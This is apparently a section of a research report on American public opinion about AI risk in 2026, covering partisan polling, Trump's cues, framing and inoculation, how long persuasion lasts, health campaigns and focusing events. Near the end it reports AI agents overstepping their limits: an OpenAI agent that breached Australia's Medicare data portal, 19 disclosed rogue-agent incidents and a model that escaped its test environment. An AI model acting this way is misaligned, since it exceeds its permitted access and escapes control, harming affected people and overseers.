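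The parties agree much more about what to do. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, large majorities in both parties said they put safety before innovation. The table compares that result with several others.

| Question and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should have a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute, June) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
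| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

People can endorse an off switch in a survey without giving anything up, so the small gaps between the parties might widen if a member of one party sponsored a real bill. But the results do show that many Republicans want precautions even though they don't consider the danger very serious.

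Nobody knows yet why liberals became more worried. They may have followed Democratic leaders, or they may distrust an industry whose executives have become close to Trump. People also tend to be gloomier about the country's future when the other party is in power. If that pessimism is the main reason, the gap could shrink or reverse after a Democrat wins the White House.

Most voters don't see either party as better on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better.

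Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) put the Democrats ahead on AI by 32% to 23%, with 44% trusting neither party or unsure. On immigration, only 20% gave one of those answers. But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%. In that poll 82% named a party, compared with 44% in AP-NORC's, probably because AP-NORC let people answer "neither" or "both equally". When people have to choose, most fall back on the party they usually support, so they may take sides fairly easily once politicians ask them to.

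### Trump's statements as cues

On September 13, 2026, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an AI slowdown, Trump rejected the idea but said that guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*).

The day after that, Trump called the danger a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes posts in which he argued that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he considered the fear of AI "even wilder" than what he called the global warming scam. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Trump's posts gave Republicans who had no opinion on superintelligence a party label for it and a comparison to global warming, an issue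 they probably had an opinion on already.

Other Republicans sent a different signal, with more than a dozen lawmakers telling the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Trump's own position also kept changing. On September 29 he announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves, with internal and external reviews (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed willing to work on them with Democrats, but not if it meant falling far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)).

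The hoax posts can't explain much of the gap that YouGov found between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's article was online by September 15, a day after the posts, so most or all of the change had probably happened already. But Trump had opposed regulation for much longer, and conservatives might have become as worried as liberals if he hadn't.

Trump's supporters did not all support his AI policy at once. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of the job he was doing as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and another 42% weren't sure. Twenty-eight percent thought Trump put safety ahead of innovation, so they had either missed the cue or received it in a different form.

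Republicans warmed to AI over the following weeks. Navigator Research measures net favorability, the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one. Among Republicans it was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October. That looks like Republicans following Trump, but his influence may not explain the whole rise, because net favorability also rose by 10 points among Americans as a whole. If Republicans made up two fifths of the sample, their 16-point rise would account for 6.4 of those 10 points, and everyone else would have risen by about 6 points on average. Few Democrats were taking their lead from Trump, so part of the September dip may have been alarm that wore off.

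Many people still haven't heard the argument. More than four in five Americans had heard some news about AI, but 83% didn't know who Amodei was. Among people who actively follow the news, 71% had heard negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of those who get their news passively. So people with little interest in the subject may side with whichever politician they hear first.

### What happens when frames compete

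In most message tests on AI, people see only one side of the argument. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when people see both. In an experiment published in 2007, they asked people about a proposal to limit urban growth. Some read that it would preserve open space, others that it would raise housing costs, and others read both arguments or weaker ones. An earlier test had established which arguments people found strong.

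A single strong argument moved opinion considerably. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly canceled out, leaving people with views close to those of people who had read neither. When a strong argument opposed a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one's side, and the weak one sometimes pushed people further away from the side it was meant to help. Repeating an argument mattered much less than its strength.

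The same can happen with a warning about superintelligence. In the earlier example, a conversation about extinction lowered a person's opinion of AI from 0.2 to −0.9. Suppose they then see an advertisement about everything AI will do for them, and the weights for convenience, jobs and extinction become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their opinion is now 1.5 − 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.25. They still believe everything they heard about extinction, but the advertisement has undone more than half of the conversation's effect on their opinion.

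No experiment seems to have tested a superintelligence warning against a strong reply. The closest test is in the study by Battiston and colleagues, where a balanced statement about jobs made people less willing to sign a petition. Hearing a good case for AI may make people's worries feel less urgent without removing them.

Real campaigns can do more than that. In 2018, voters in Washington State rejected a fee on carbon emissions by about 57% to 43%, although a poll the month before had shown it ahead. Oil companies had led a campaign against it that cost more than $30 million. Undecided voters often end up voting no on ballot measures, so the advertising may not fully explain the defeat.

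### The industry's case and its money

Opponents of strict rules make three main arguments. First, AI already speeds up drug discovery and gives ordinary people cheaper legal and medical help, so premature rules could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Second, a slowdown in the United States might let China take the lead. Third, the fear may be overblown, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Trump's adviser David Sacks have argued. Only the third argument involves denying the danger, so someone could take extinction seriously and still oppose a pause because they would rather an American company build superintelligence than a Chinese one.

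The growth argument does badly in polls. When the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked whether the government should focus on safety reviews or on the opportunities of AI, 69% chose safety and 19% chose opportunity. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, only 9% opposed independent safety standards that might slow development. These results show which argument people prefer after a sentence or two, but not what months of advertising would do.

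The opponents' stronger argument is China. Ortutay and Sanders reported that slightly under half of adults considered competing with countries like China highly important, well below the share who said so of human control. But people rated those goals separately. Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that when a Politico poll made respondents weigh one against the other, they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. A campaign that never mentions China leaves this argument unanswered. Campaigners could reply that an AI nobody controls is no use to the country that builds it, or call for an agreement that binds China too.

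Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and reported raising $125 million that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An allied group announced a $10 million advertising campaign on the benefits of AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support safeguards. Because Anthropic is also an AI company, its funding gives skeptics a reason to distrust the safety side.

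Much of this spending goes on advertisements about issues other than AI. An early target of Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Its advertisements attacked him over immigration enforcement, because he had once worked for the software company Palantir. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's political fund also spent heavily on races with advertisements that rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. This kind of campaign works if other legislators notice what happened to Bores, even if nobody changes their mind about superintelligence, and a better message about extinction doesn't reassure those legislators.

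### Warning people about misleading arguments

Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened version of a misleading argument, along with a rebuttal, before they meet the full version. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the experiments and found that inoculated people were 0.43 standard deviations more resistant to a later attack on their views than people who had received nothing.

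In 2017, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether warning people about misleading claims on climate change could protect them from those claims. They showed about 2,000 Americans a message that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change, a petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagree, or both. Before seeing the petition, some people read a general warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public. Others also learned about specific problems with the petition, such as fake signatures from Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. The table shows how people's estimates of scientific agreement changed.

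| What people saw | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| The 97% message | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| Both | about 0 |
| Both, after a general warning | +6 |
| Both, after a general warning and a specific rebuttal | +13 |

The specific rebuttal preserved about two thirds of the original effect, and the general warning about a third. But people answered within minutes, and the question measured their beliefs about what scientists think, which are much easier to change than support for a policy. In 2024 Tobia Spampatti and colleagues tested six kinds of inoculation on 6,816 people in 12 countries, who then read real climate disinformation. The disinformation did harm, and the inoculations gave almost no protection.

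For AI, inoculation could work against specific false claims, such as that a machine can only do what someone programs it to do. It isn't suited to the argument about China, because that argument raises a real consideration. Telling people to ignore it would mislead them, and would probably leave them suspicious when they heard a thoughtful person make the argument.

Opponents of regulation can also inoculate people against warnings about AI. Basu writes that Sacks has attributed such warnings to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested September's alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election. Someone who hears these accusations first may treat the next warning from a scientist as part of the operation. Campaigners can make the accusations less convincing by disclosing who pays them and by appearing early with Republicans who reached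 the same conclusion for their own reasons.

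## How long a message lasts and what repetition adds

The effect of a warning may fade over time even if it survives an opposing campaign. Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of the message, but someone who hears about superintelligence in March may not vote until November.

In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Alexander Coppock considers two reasons why an effect might shrink after the survey ends. People may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or they may forget what they read. Later experiences also weaken the effect. People in an experiment answer right after reading the warning, but readers at home go on to deal with a grocery bill, use a chatbot that helps with homework, and hear a politician call the danger a hoax.

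This is probably a bigger problem for salience than for concern, because an open question about the country's biggest problem doesn't remind people of a warning they read weeks ago.

### Advertising that fades within days

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the first ads of Rick Perry's campaign for reelection as governor of Texas. In early 2006, the campaign let political scientists randomize these ads, with about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The researchers randomly assigned when the television ads would start in each media market and how many would run, and polled voters by phone.

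The ads raised Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they aired, according to J-PAL, a research center for randomized experiments. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Advertising at full volume cost about $3 million a week. A five-point shift is 700,000 Texas voters, so each cost less than $5, but the campaign would have had to pay again the next week to keep them.

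Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found a similar pattern in the 2000 presidential election. They compared the ads in each media market with the preferences of about 12,000 people interviewed on different days of the campaign. Seeing an ad on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of seeing one in the previous six weeks. Half of the effect disappeared in about four days, and in one or two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House.

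These half-lives are rough because they depend on which curve researchers fit to the data. For the presidential race, one curve gave 11 days and another gave 2. The curves that fit best fell steeply and then leveled off, with 5% to 10% of the effect left after six weeks. Hill and colleagues think most people answer survey questions from whatever they happen to remember, while a minority form a judgment as they listen and keep it after they have forgotten the ad.

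The ads had large effects on less educated people, but those effects also faded fastest. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because people who care less about a subject rely more on short-term memory. Education isn't the same as interest in technology, but the explanation should also apply to people with little interest in technology. If so, the largest effect measured in a message test could be in the group where it will fade soonest.

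A short-lived effect can still matter if it comes at the right moment. Each viewing of an ad on the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect on county vote totals as a viewing of an earlier ad. An AI campaign with little money might therefore do better to advertise in the week before a vote on a bill than to spread its ads across the year.

### Articles and conversations

Written arguments can last longer than television ads. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five opinion pieces and found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale, which lasted at least a month. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that a short article or video clip about marijuana or breaking up technology companies could still affect opinions up to a week later. These participants had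 agreed to read or watch, whereas a television viewer may miss the ad. They also weren't hearing daily rebuttals from an opposing side, as they would during an election.

The best-known evidence for a lasting effect comes from doorstep conversations. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports an experiment in which 56 canvassers talked to voters in Miami for about ten minutes each. They asked people to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same way. A comparison group talked about recycling. About 500 people took part, and they later answered surveys that had no obvious connection to the visit. Feelings toward transgender people improved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the difference was still there three months later.

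Knocking on doors alone doesn't produce this result. Broockman and Kalla pooled 49 field experiments on ordinary campaign contact in American general elections and found an average effect on vote choice of about zero. In later experiments on prejudice, canvassers and voters exchanged personal stories without judging each other. These conversations had effects that lasted at least four months, though they were much smaller than in Miami. Conversations without the stories had no clear effect.

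The effect of a long conversation can also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants discuss policy by text message with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 replied.

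| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) |
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |

Most of these people replied much later than the Miami voters did, which may explain part of the difference. The conversations also took place by text, between strangers who never saw each other. Stories alone don't seem to be enough to close the gap. The persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71% of the human conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the rest.

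Nobody seems to have tested doorstep conversations about superintelligence. Canvassers can ask most people about a time they felt judged, but they couldn't ask about a loss of control to a machine, because nobody has lived through one. Volunteers would also need about 450,000 hours to talk to 1% of American adults for ten minutes each, not counting the walk between houses or the people who don't answer the door.

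### AI messages after a delay

Studies of AI messages rarely survey people again later. Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% during an event at Harvard, but they didn't survey the audience again. Hou and colleagues measured the effect of their "Doomsday" articles in the same session that people read them, and they call for research on repeated exposure. The dial tests behind Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recorded people's reactions while they were still listening.

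The two randomized studies that measured effects after a delay had different results. Two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect from the job-loss prediction they tested, though their follow-up survey was smaller and could have missed a modest effect.

The other study began in February 2023, when researchers hired more than 1,500 Americans through an online labor market. As part of the job, some sorted expert comments about AI's benefits, some sorted comments about its harms, and some sorted comments about fashion. Several days later, the workers took a survey that seemed to come from a different employer, so they were unlikely to be answering to please the first one. Those who had read about AI's benefits had become more supportive of governments using it to make decisions, and those who had read about its harms had become less supportive, even when the comments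 contradicted their earlier opinions. But several days is a short time, and the comments weren't about extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory's founder reported lasting changes of mind about extinction, but participants in the organization's published research all received the same kind of material, with no comparison group. No randomized experiment appears to have tested whether a warning about extinction still has an effect a week or more later.

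### The arithmetic of repetition

If one message fades, a campaign can send another. Suppose a message has an effect of E points and a half-life of h. After time t, the remaining effect is:

remaining effect = E × 2^(−t/h)

If the campaign repeats the message every d weeks, each repeat adds E points to whatever is left of the earlier ones. The total rises until the amount lost between two messages equals the amount that each message adds. From then on, the effect just after each message is:

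peak = E ÷ (1 − 2^(−d/h))

The low point, just before the next message, is E points lower. The table shows an invented message with an effect of 4 points and a half-life of two weeks.

| Schedule | After 1 message | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Eventual peak | Eventual low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 4 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Every week | 4 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 9.7 |

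On the four-week schedule, three quarters of the effect disappears before the next message arrives. Weekly messages build on one another, but how much depends on the half-life. With the four-day half-life that Hill and colleagues found for presidential ads, the effect of even weekly messages would peak at only 5.7 points and fall to 1.7 between messages.

The model overstates the benefit of repetition. In it, the fiftieth message adds as much as the first, so four times as many messages produce four times the average effect. A real campaign runs out of people to persuade. If only 8% of the public would ever change their minds, a peak of 13.7 points is impossible.

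An advertising experiment published by Hubert Zielske in 1959 shows these diminishing returns. Two groups of women received the same 13 food ads by mail, one group weekly and the other every four weeks. After the last weekly ad, 63% of the first group remembered the advertising, but that share halved within four weeks. The second group reached only 48%, at the end of the year. Averaged over the whole year, though, 29% of the second group remembered the ads, compared with 21% of the first. The model would have predicted about the same average for both, so ads that came close together seem to have added less. The experiment measured only whether the women remembered the ads, not whether they agreed with them.

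Repetition can also annoy people. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same argument one, three or five times. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but lower again after five. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment on partisan news in which a second exposure added less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. They had hoped to measure how the effects of repeated exposure add up, but calculated that they would need an unrealistic number of participants, even though their first experiment had begun with 7,393.

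Repetition can also reach people who missed the message the first time, an advantage the model leaves out. In the earlier example based on Zaller's model, someone with little interest in superintelligence had a 10% chance of receiving a warning. Ten independent chances would raise the probability of receiving at least one to 65%. But the chances are rarely independent, because someone who skips the news on Monday will probably skip it on Tuesday. Appearing once on each of ten different programs should therefore reach more of these people than appearing ten times on the same one.

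### What sustained health campaigns achieved

Health agencies have paid for repeated messaging, which AI campaigners can so far only model. Leslie Snyder and colleagues (2004) pooled evaluations of American health campaigns and found small effects on behavior. The average correlation between a campaign and the behavior it promoted was 0.15 for seat belt campaigns and 0.05 for anti-smoking campaigns. If about half of people would do something without a campaign, a correlation of 0.05 means that roughly 5 percentage points more do it with one. Campaigns that included enforcement, such as police ticketing drivers without seat belts, did better than those using messages alone.

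The table compares "truth", a campaign against tobacco companies, with two other large American campaigns. "Tips From Former Smokers" showed people living with the damage from smoking, and the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign mainly tried to keep teenagers off marijuana.

| Campaign | Cost | Exposure | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truth", 2000–2002 | about $324 million | roughly 40 to 200 viewings per teenager over two years, depending on the area | media markets with more and less advertising | 1.6 points fewer students smoking |
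| "Tips", 2012 | about $48 million | about 10 viewings per adult over three months | the same smokers before and after | 3.7 points more smokers trying to quit |
| Anti-drug campaign, 1998–2004 | nearly $1 billion | two or three ads a week for a typical young person | young people who recalled more and fewer ads | no fall in marijuana use |

Student smoking fell from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, and Farrelly and colleagues credited 22% of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the "truth" campaign. Most of the fall had other causes, such as a price increase of 45 cents a pack by the largest tobacco companies in November 1998, after they settled lawsuits with the states. Farrelly and colleagues adjusted their estimate for cigarette prices.

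An Australian study separated the effect of advertising from the effects of taxes and smoking bans more directly. Melanie Wakefield and colleagues (2008) tracked adult smoking month by month from 1995 to 2006. About four antismoking ads per person per month lowered the smoking rate by 0.3 percentage points. Raising the price of a pack by 0.03% of average weekly earnings, which is 30 cents if average earnings are $1,000 a week, lowered it by the same amount. Laws against smoking in restaurants had no detectable effect on the smoking rate. A small tax therefore achieved as much as the ads, without needing a new advertising budget every month.

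The first "Tips" evaluation had no comparison group, so part of the rise in quit attempts might have happened anyway. In 2013 Tim McAfee and colleagues dealt with this by giving 67 randomly chosen media markets three times as much advertising as the others. In the markets with extra ads, 38.8% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) used a separate government health survey and also found more quit attempts where more ads had run.

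These results also suggest how much repetition adds. The standard amount of advertising raised quit attempts by about 3.7 points in 2012. In 2013, adding twice that amount to the standard campaign raised them by another 3.9 points, so each additional ad was about half as effective as the first ones. The comparison is rough, since it combines two years and two methods, but it fits Zielske's result.

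*Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) credits the campaign with 16.4 million quit attempts and about one million lasting quits between 2012 and 2018. These totals don't show whether the ads lost their effect over time. Neither do the yearly figures for 2012 to 2015 in *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation*, because the paper uses the same estimate for every year. It multiplies the number of smokers by 4.3% to get the extra quit attempts per quarter.

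An ad whose effect fades can still have a permanent result if it gets a smoker to quit for good. Concern about superintelligence has no similar end point, but it can lead to a law that stays in force after voters forget why they wanted it. This is another reason for campaigns to aim at a particular bill. They would still need a lot of money. At 2012 prices, the $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action would pay to show each American adult an ad about four times.

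The anti-drug campaign had far more money and failed. Robert Hornik and colleagues (2008) interviewed thousands of young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004. Nearly all of them had seen the ads, so the researchers had to compare those who recalled more ads with those who recalled fewer. Most analyses showed no effect. In some, young people who recalled more ads were later more likely to start using marijuana, or to think that their peers used it. Hornik and colleagues suggest that young people may have concluded from so many warnings that drug use was common.

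A warning about superintelligence can also carry an unintended message, even though teenagers can't try superintelligence the way they can try a drug. An ad that says companies are racing ahead and nobody is stopping them, repeated every week, might convince people that nobody can stop them. In 2005 the government replaced the anti-drug ads with a campaign called "Above the Influence", which presented avoiding drugs as independence. Michael Slater and colleagues later found that 8% of students who knew the new campaign started using marijuana, compared with 12% of those who didn't. The students who noticed the ads may have differed in other ways, but changing the message seems to have done more to discourage marijuana use than years of repeating the old one.

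## How events turn worry into a political priority

A disaster can fill the news for weeks, while campaigns have to pay each time they repeat a message. Some people who fear superintelligence expect the public to act only after a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive. There have already been warning shots for nuclear power and climate change, and most of them moved voters less than campaigners had hoped.

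### How the news makes an issue important

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, whether or not the coverage changes their opinions on those issues. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the amount of coverage each received almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.96.

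Editors might have been following their readers' concerns, so Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder ran an experiment, published in 1982. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news for several days, and edited extra stories about weaknesses in the American military into some broadcasts. People who saw those stories moved defense from sixth to second in a list of eight national problems. Its rank didn't change among people who saw other news.

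News coverage of an event soon fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts know about a problem and the public ignores it. Then something alarms people, who are confident that the country can solve the problem. Next they learn what they would have to give up to solve it. In the fourth stage, their interest declines as they get discouraged or bored. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and laws that politicians created when interest was highest often survive.

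Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and don't stay exciting. AI partly fits, since many people use chatbots and few have suffered serious harm from them so far.

The alarm in the second stage often comes from a focusing event. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines this as a sudden, rare event that does harm, or reveals the potential for greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at roughly the same time. John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the top of Washington's agenda, argued that such events open a short "policy window". A law can pass only if somebody already has a proposal ready and politicians have a reason to support it.

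### Reactors, wildfires and recessions

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The polling network WIN-Gallup International then asked people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear power and what they had thought before the accident. Support fell from 57% to 49%, though people may have misremembered their earlier views. In the United States, Gallup found 57% in favor both just before the accident and a year later. American support fell to 44% in 2016, when gas was cheap and there was no accident, and rose to 61% by 2025.

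Germany reacted differently. Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the lives of the country's reactors the previous autumn, but she suspended the extension three days after the tsunami. Two weeks later the Green party, which had opposed nuclear power for three decades, won enough votes to lead the state of Baden-Württemberg. By the summer, parliament had voted to close every reactor. Germans and Americans had watched the same accident, but Germany had a large antinuclear movement, a party that would benefit, and an earlier phase-out law to return to.

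The law also outlasted public support for it. When the last reactors closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said the phase-out was wrong. This should encourage campaigners who want a permanent limit on superintelligence, but worry anyone who thinks a frightened parliament might choose the wrong limit.

Unusual weather has a smaller effect on views about climate change. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin found that Americans were one percentage point more likely to see solid evidence of global warming for every three degrees Fahrenheit that the past week had been warmer than normal. The effect soon wore off. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that Californians' support for costly environmental ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 points within five kilometers of a recent wildfire. There was almost no effect beyond 15 kilometers, or in Republican areas at any distance.

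A weak economy can cancel out much of this. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in a state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". That fits Carmichael and Brulle's finding that news coverage of the climate depended partly on the economy.

One explanation is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear pushes out an old one. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) tested this with data from the Covid pandemic. Their results suggest that attention is limited in this way but worry is not. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell. But people who became more worried about Covid did not become less worried about the climate, and if anything became slightly more worried about it.

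That would explain how 73% of Americans can be concerned about AI and human survival while almost nobody brings the subject up. The war in Iran and the price of groceries probably take attention away from AI without making anyone feel safer about it. Campaigners therefore gain little by arguing that AI is worse than climate change, but they could lose a lot by launching in the first week of a war.

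### AI in the news, 2023 to 2026

To see whether an event changed opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after it, and few pollsters have repeated their questions about AI often enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) has one useful pair of results, and Pew and the Quinnipiac University Poll have others.

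| Event | Closest repeated measure |
|---|---|
| March and May 2023: open letter for a six-month pause, then the CAIS statement on extinction | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew): 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 |
| August 2025: press reports of suicides after chatbot use | Google searches for "AI regulation": near zero before, rising afterward |
| October 2025: statement calling for a ban on superintelligence | AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac): 44% in April 2025, roughly 53% in March 2026 |
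| May to July 2026: OpenAI agents misbehave, and news of it begins to spread | AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg): 42% in spring, 39% in June and July |
| September 2026: more rogue-agent news, a prominent resignation, calls for a slowdown | More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac): 53%, little changed since March |

The largest jump came in 2023 and is the hardest to explain. Between Pew's two surveys, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Either open letter could have contributed, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, so the letters' central claim probably wasn't what worried most people. Concern then held steady, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, rather than fading the way Downs expected attention to.

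The reports of suicides are the best candidate for a focusing event because nothing else obviously explains the rise in searches. A policy window was also open. California legislators had been working on a companion chatbot bill since January 2025, after an earlier death in Florida. They passed it in September, weeks after the new reports, and the governor signed it in October. The law requires safeguards for vulnerable users but does not address superintelligence.

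The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that companies can do it safely. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but its effect on opinion is unknown. The eleven months between Quinnipiac's two polls included the suicides, the statement and a lot of news about jobs.

News reports in 2026 described AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, doing things nobody had asked for. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age (2026), reported that the government learned of it only in September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published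 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

These stories reached the public slowly. Most people in Engagious's focus groups that summer had never heard of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, so the flat Annenberg result is weak evidence of how people react to such news once they hear it.

The public heard about the risk in September, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei and other company leaders backed a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that by September 18 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. One poll can't show whether this was new.

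Quinnipiac's unchanged 53% is evidence that the public did not turn against AI in general that month. But the question was about daily life, and someone who had just read about a rogue agent could still expect AI to help with their taxes. YouGov's question about the end of humanity is more relevant, but its readings are three years apart, so liberals' worry could have risen before any of the events of 2026.

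Events and campaigns are also harder to tell apart for AI than for nuclear power. Campaigners chose when to publish the open letters, Coxon when to resign, and Amodei when to call for a slowdown, whereas nobody chose the date of the tsunami. The Medicare breach is more like an accident, so a pollster could estimate its effect by comparing Australia with a similar country, such as New Zealand, before and after September 2026. Nobody appears to have done so.

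### Stakes people can see, and neighbors who share them

People don't automatically give priority to whatever threatens them most. Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that people attach importance to an issue when it affects their own interests, a group they identify with, or a value they hold. However, David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed decades of American research and found that people's material interests usually predicted their political opinions poorly, except when the stakes were large and obvious, such as a property tax cut for homeowners.

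The stakes of superintelligence could hardly be larger, but they are not obvious. People who live next to a burned hillside can see what a fire does, which may be why the effect of wildfires in California faded within a few miles.

Whether people act also depends on whether they think others will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100. One person will riot alone, a second will join if one other has started, a third after two, and so on. Everyone ends up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first riots, although the crowd's average willingness has barely changed. A campaign can fail in the same way if each worried person thinks nobody else is worried.

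Climate researchers have found that people underestimate how many others support climate action. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans about major climate policies. Between 66% and 80% supported them, but people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Sixty-nine percent said they would, but respondents thought only 43% of others would.

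Telling people the real figures has had mixed results. In an experiment by Andre and colleagues, it increased American adults' donations to a climate charity and support for climate policies, especially among people who doubted climate change. In 11 countries, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested a short message about public agreement. It mostly had no effect, but it made people slightly more willing to state their own view, which might still matter in Granovetter's crowd.

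No similar experiment on superintelligence seems to exist, and campaigners shouldn't assume that people have the same misperception about it. Someone who has read that three quarters of the country is worried may already think that everyone is. Researchers would first have to ask people to estimate what share of their neighbors want limits on AI companies.

### Data centers as a test case

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, became a political issue without any single disaster. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to a new one nearby rose from 49% in the spring of 2026 to 61% in June and July. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 65% in March (Quorum Report, *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers*, 2026) to 72% by September.

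The share of these people who voted on the issue ranges from more than half to almost none. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several of the polls below.

| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose an AI data center in their community (Quinnipiac, September) | 72% |
| AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote (NBC exit poll) | 56% |
| Data-center construction is extremely important to their vote (Gallup, October) | 30% |
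| AI and data centers were a crucial factor in their vote (NBC exit poll) | 23% |
| Data centers were the most important issue in their vote (TrueDot, October 29) | 3% |

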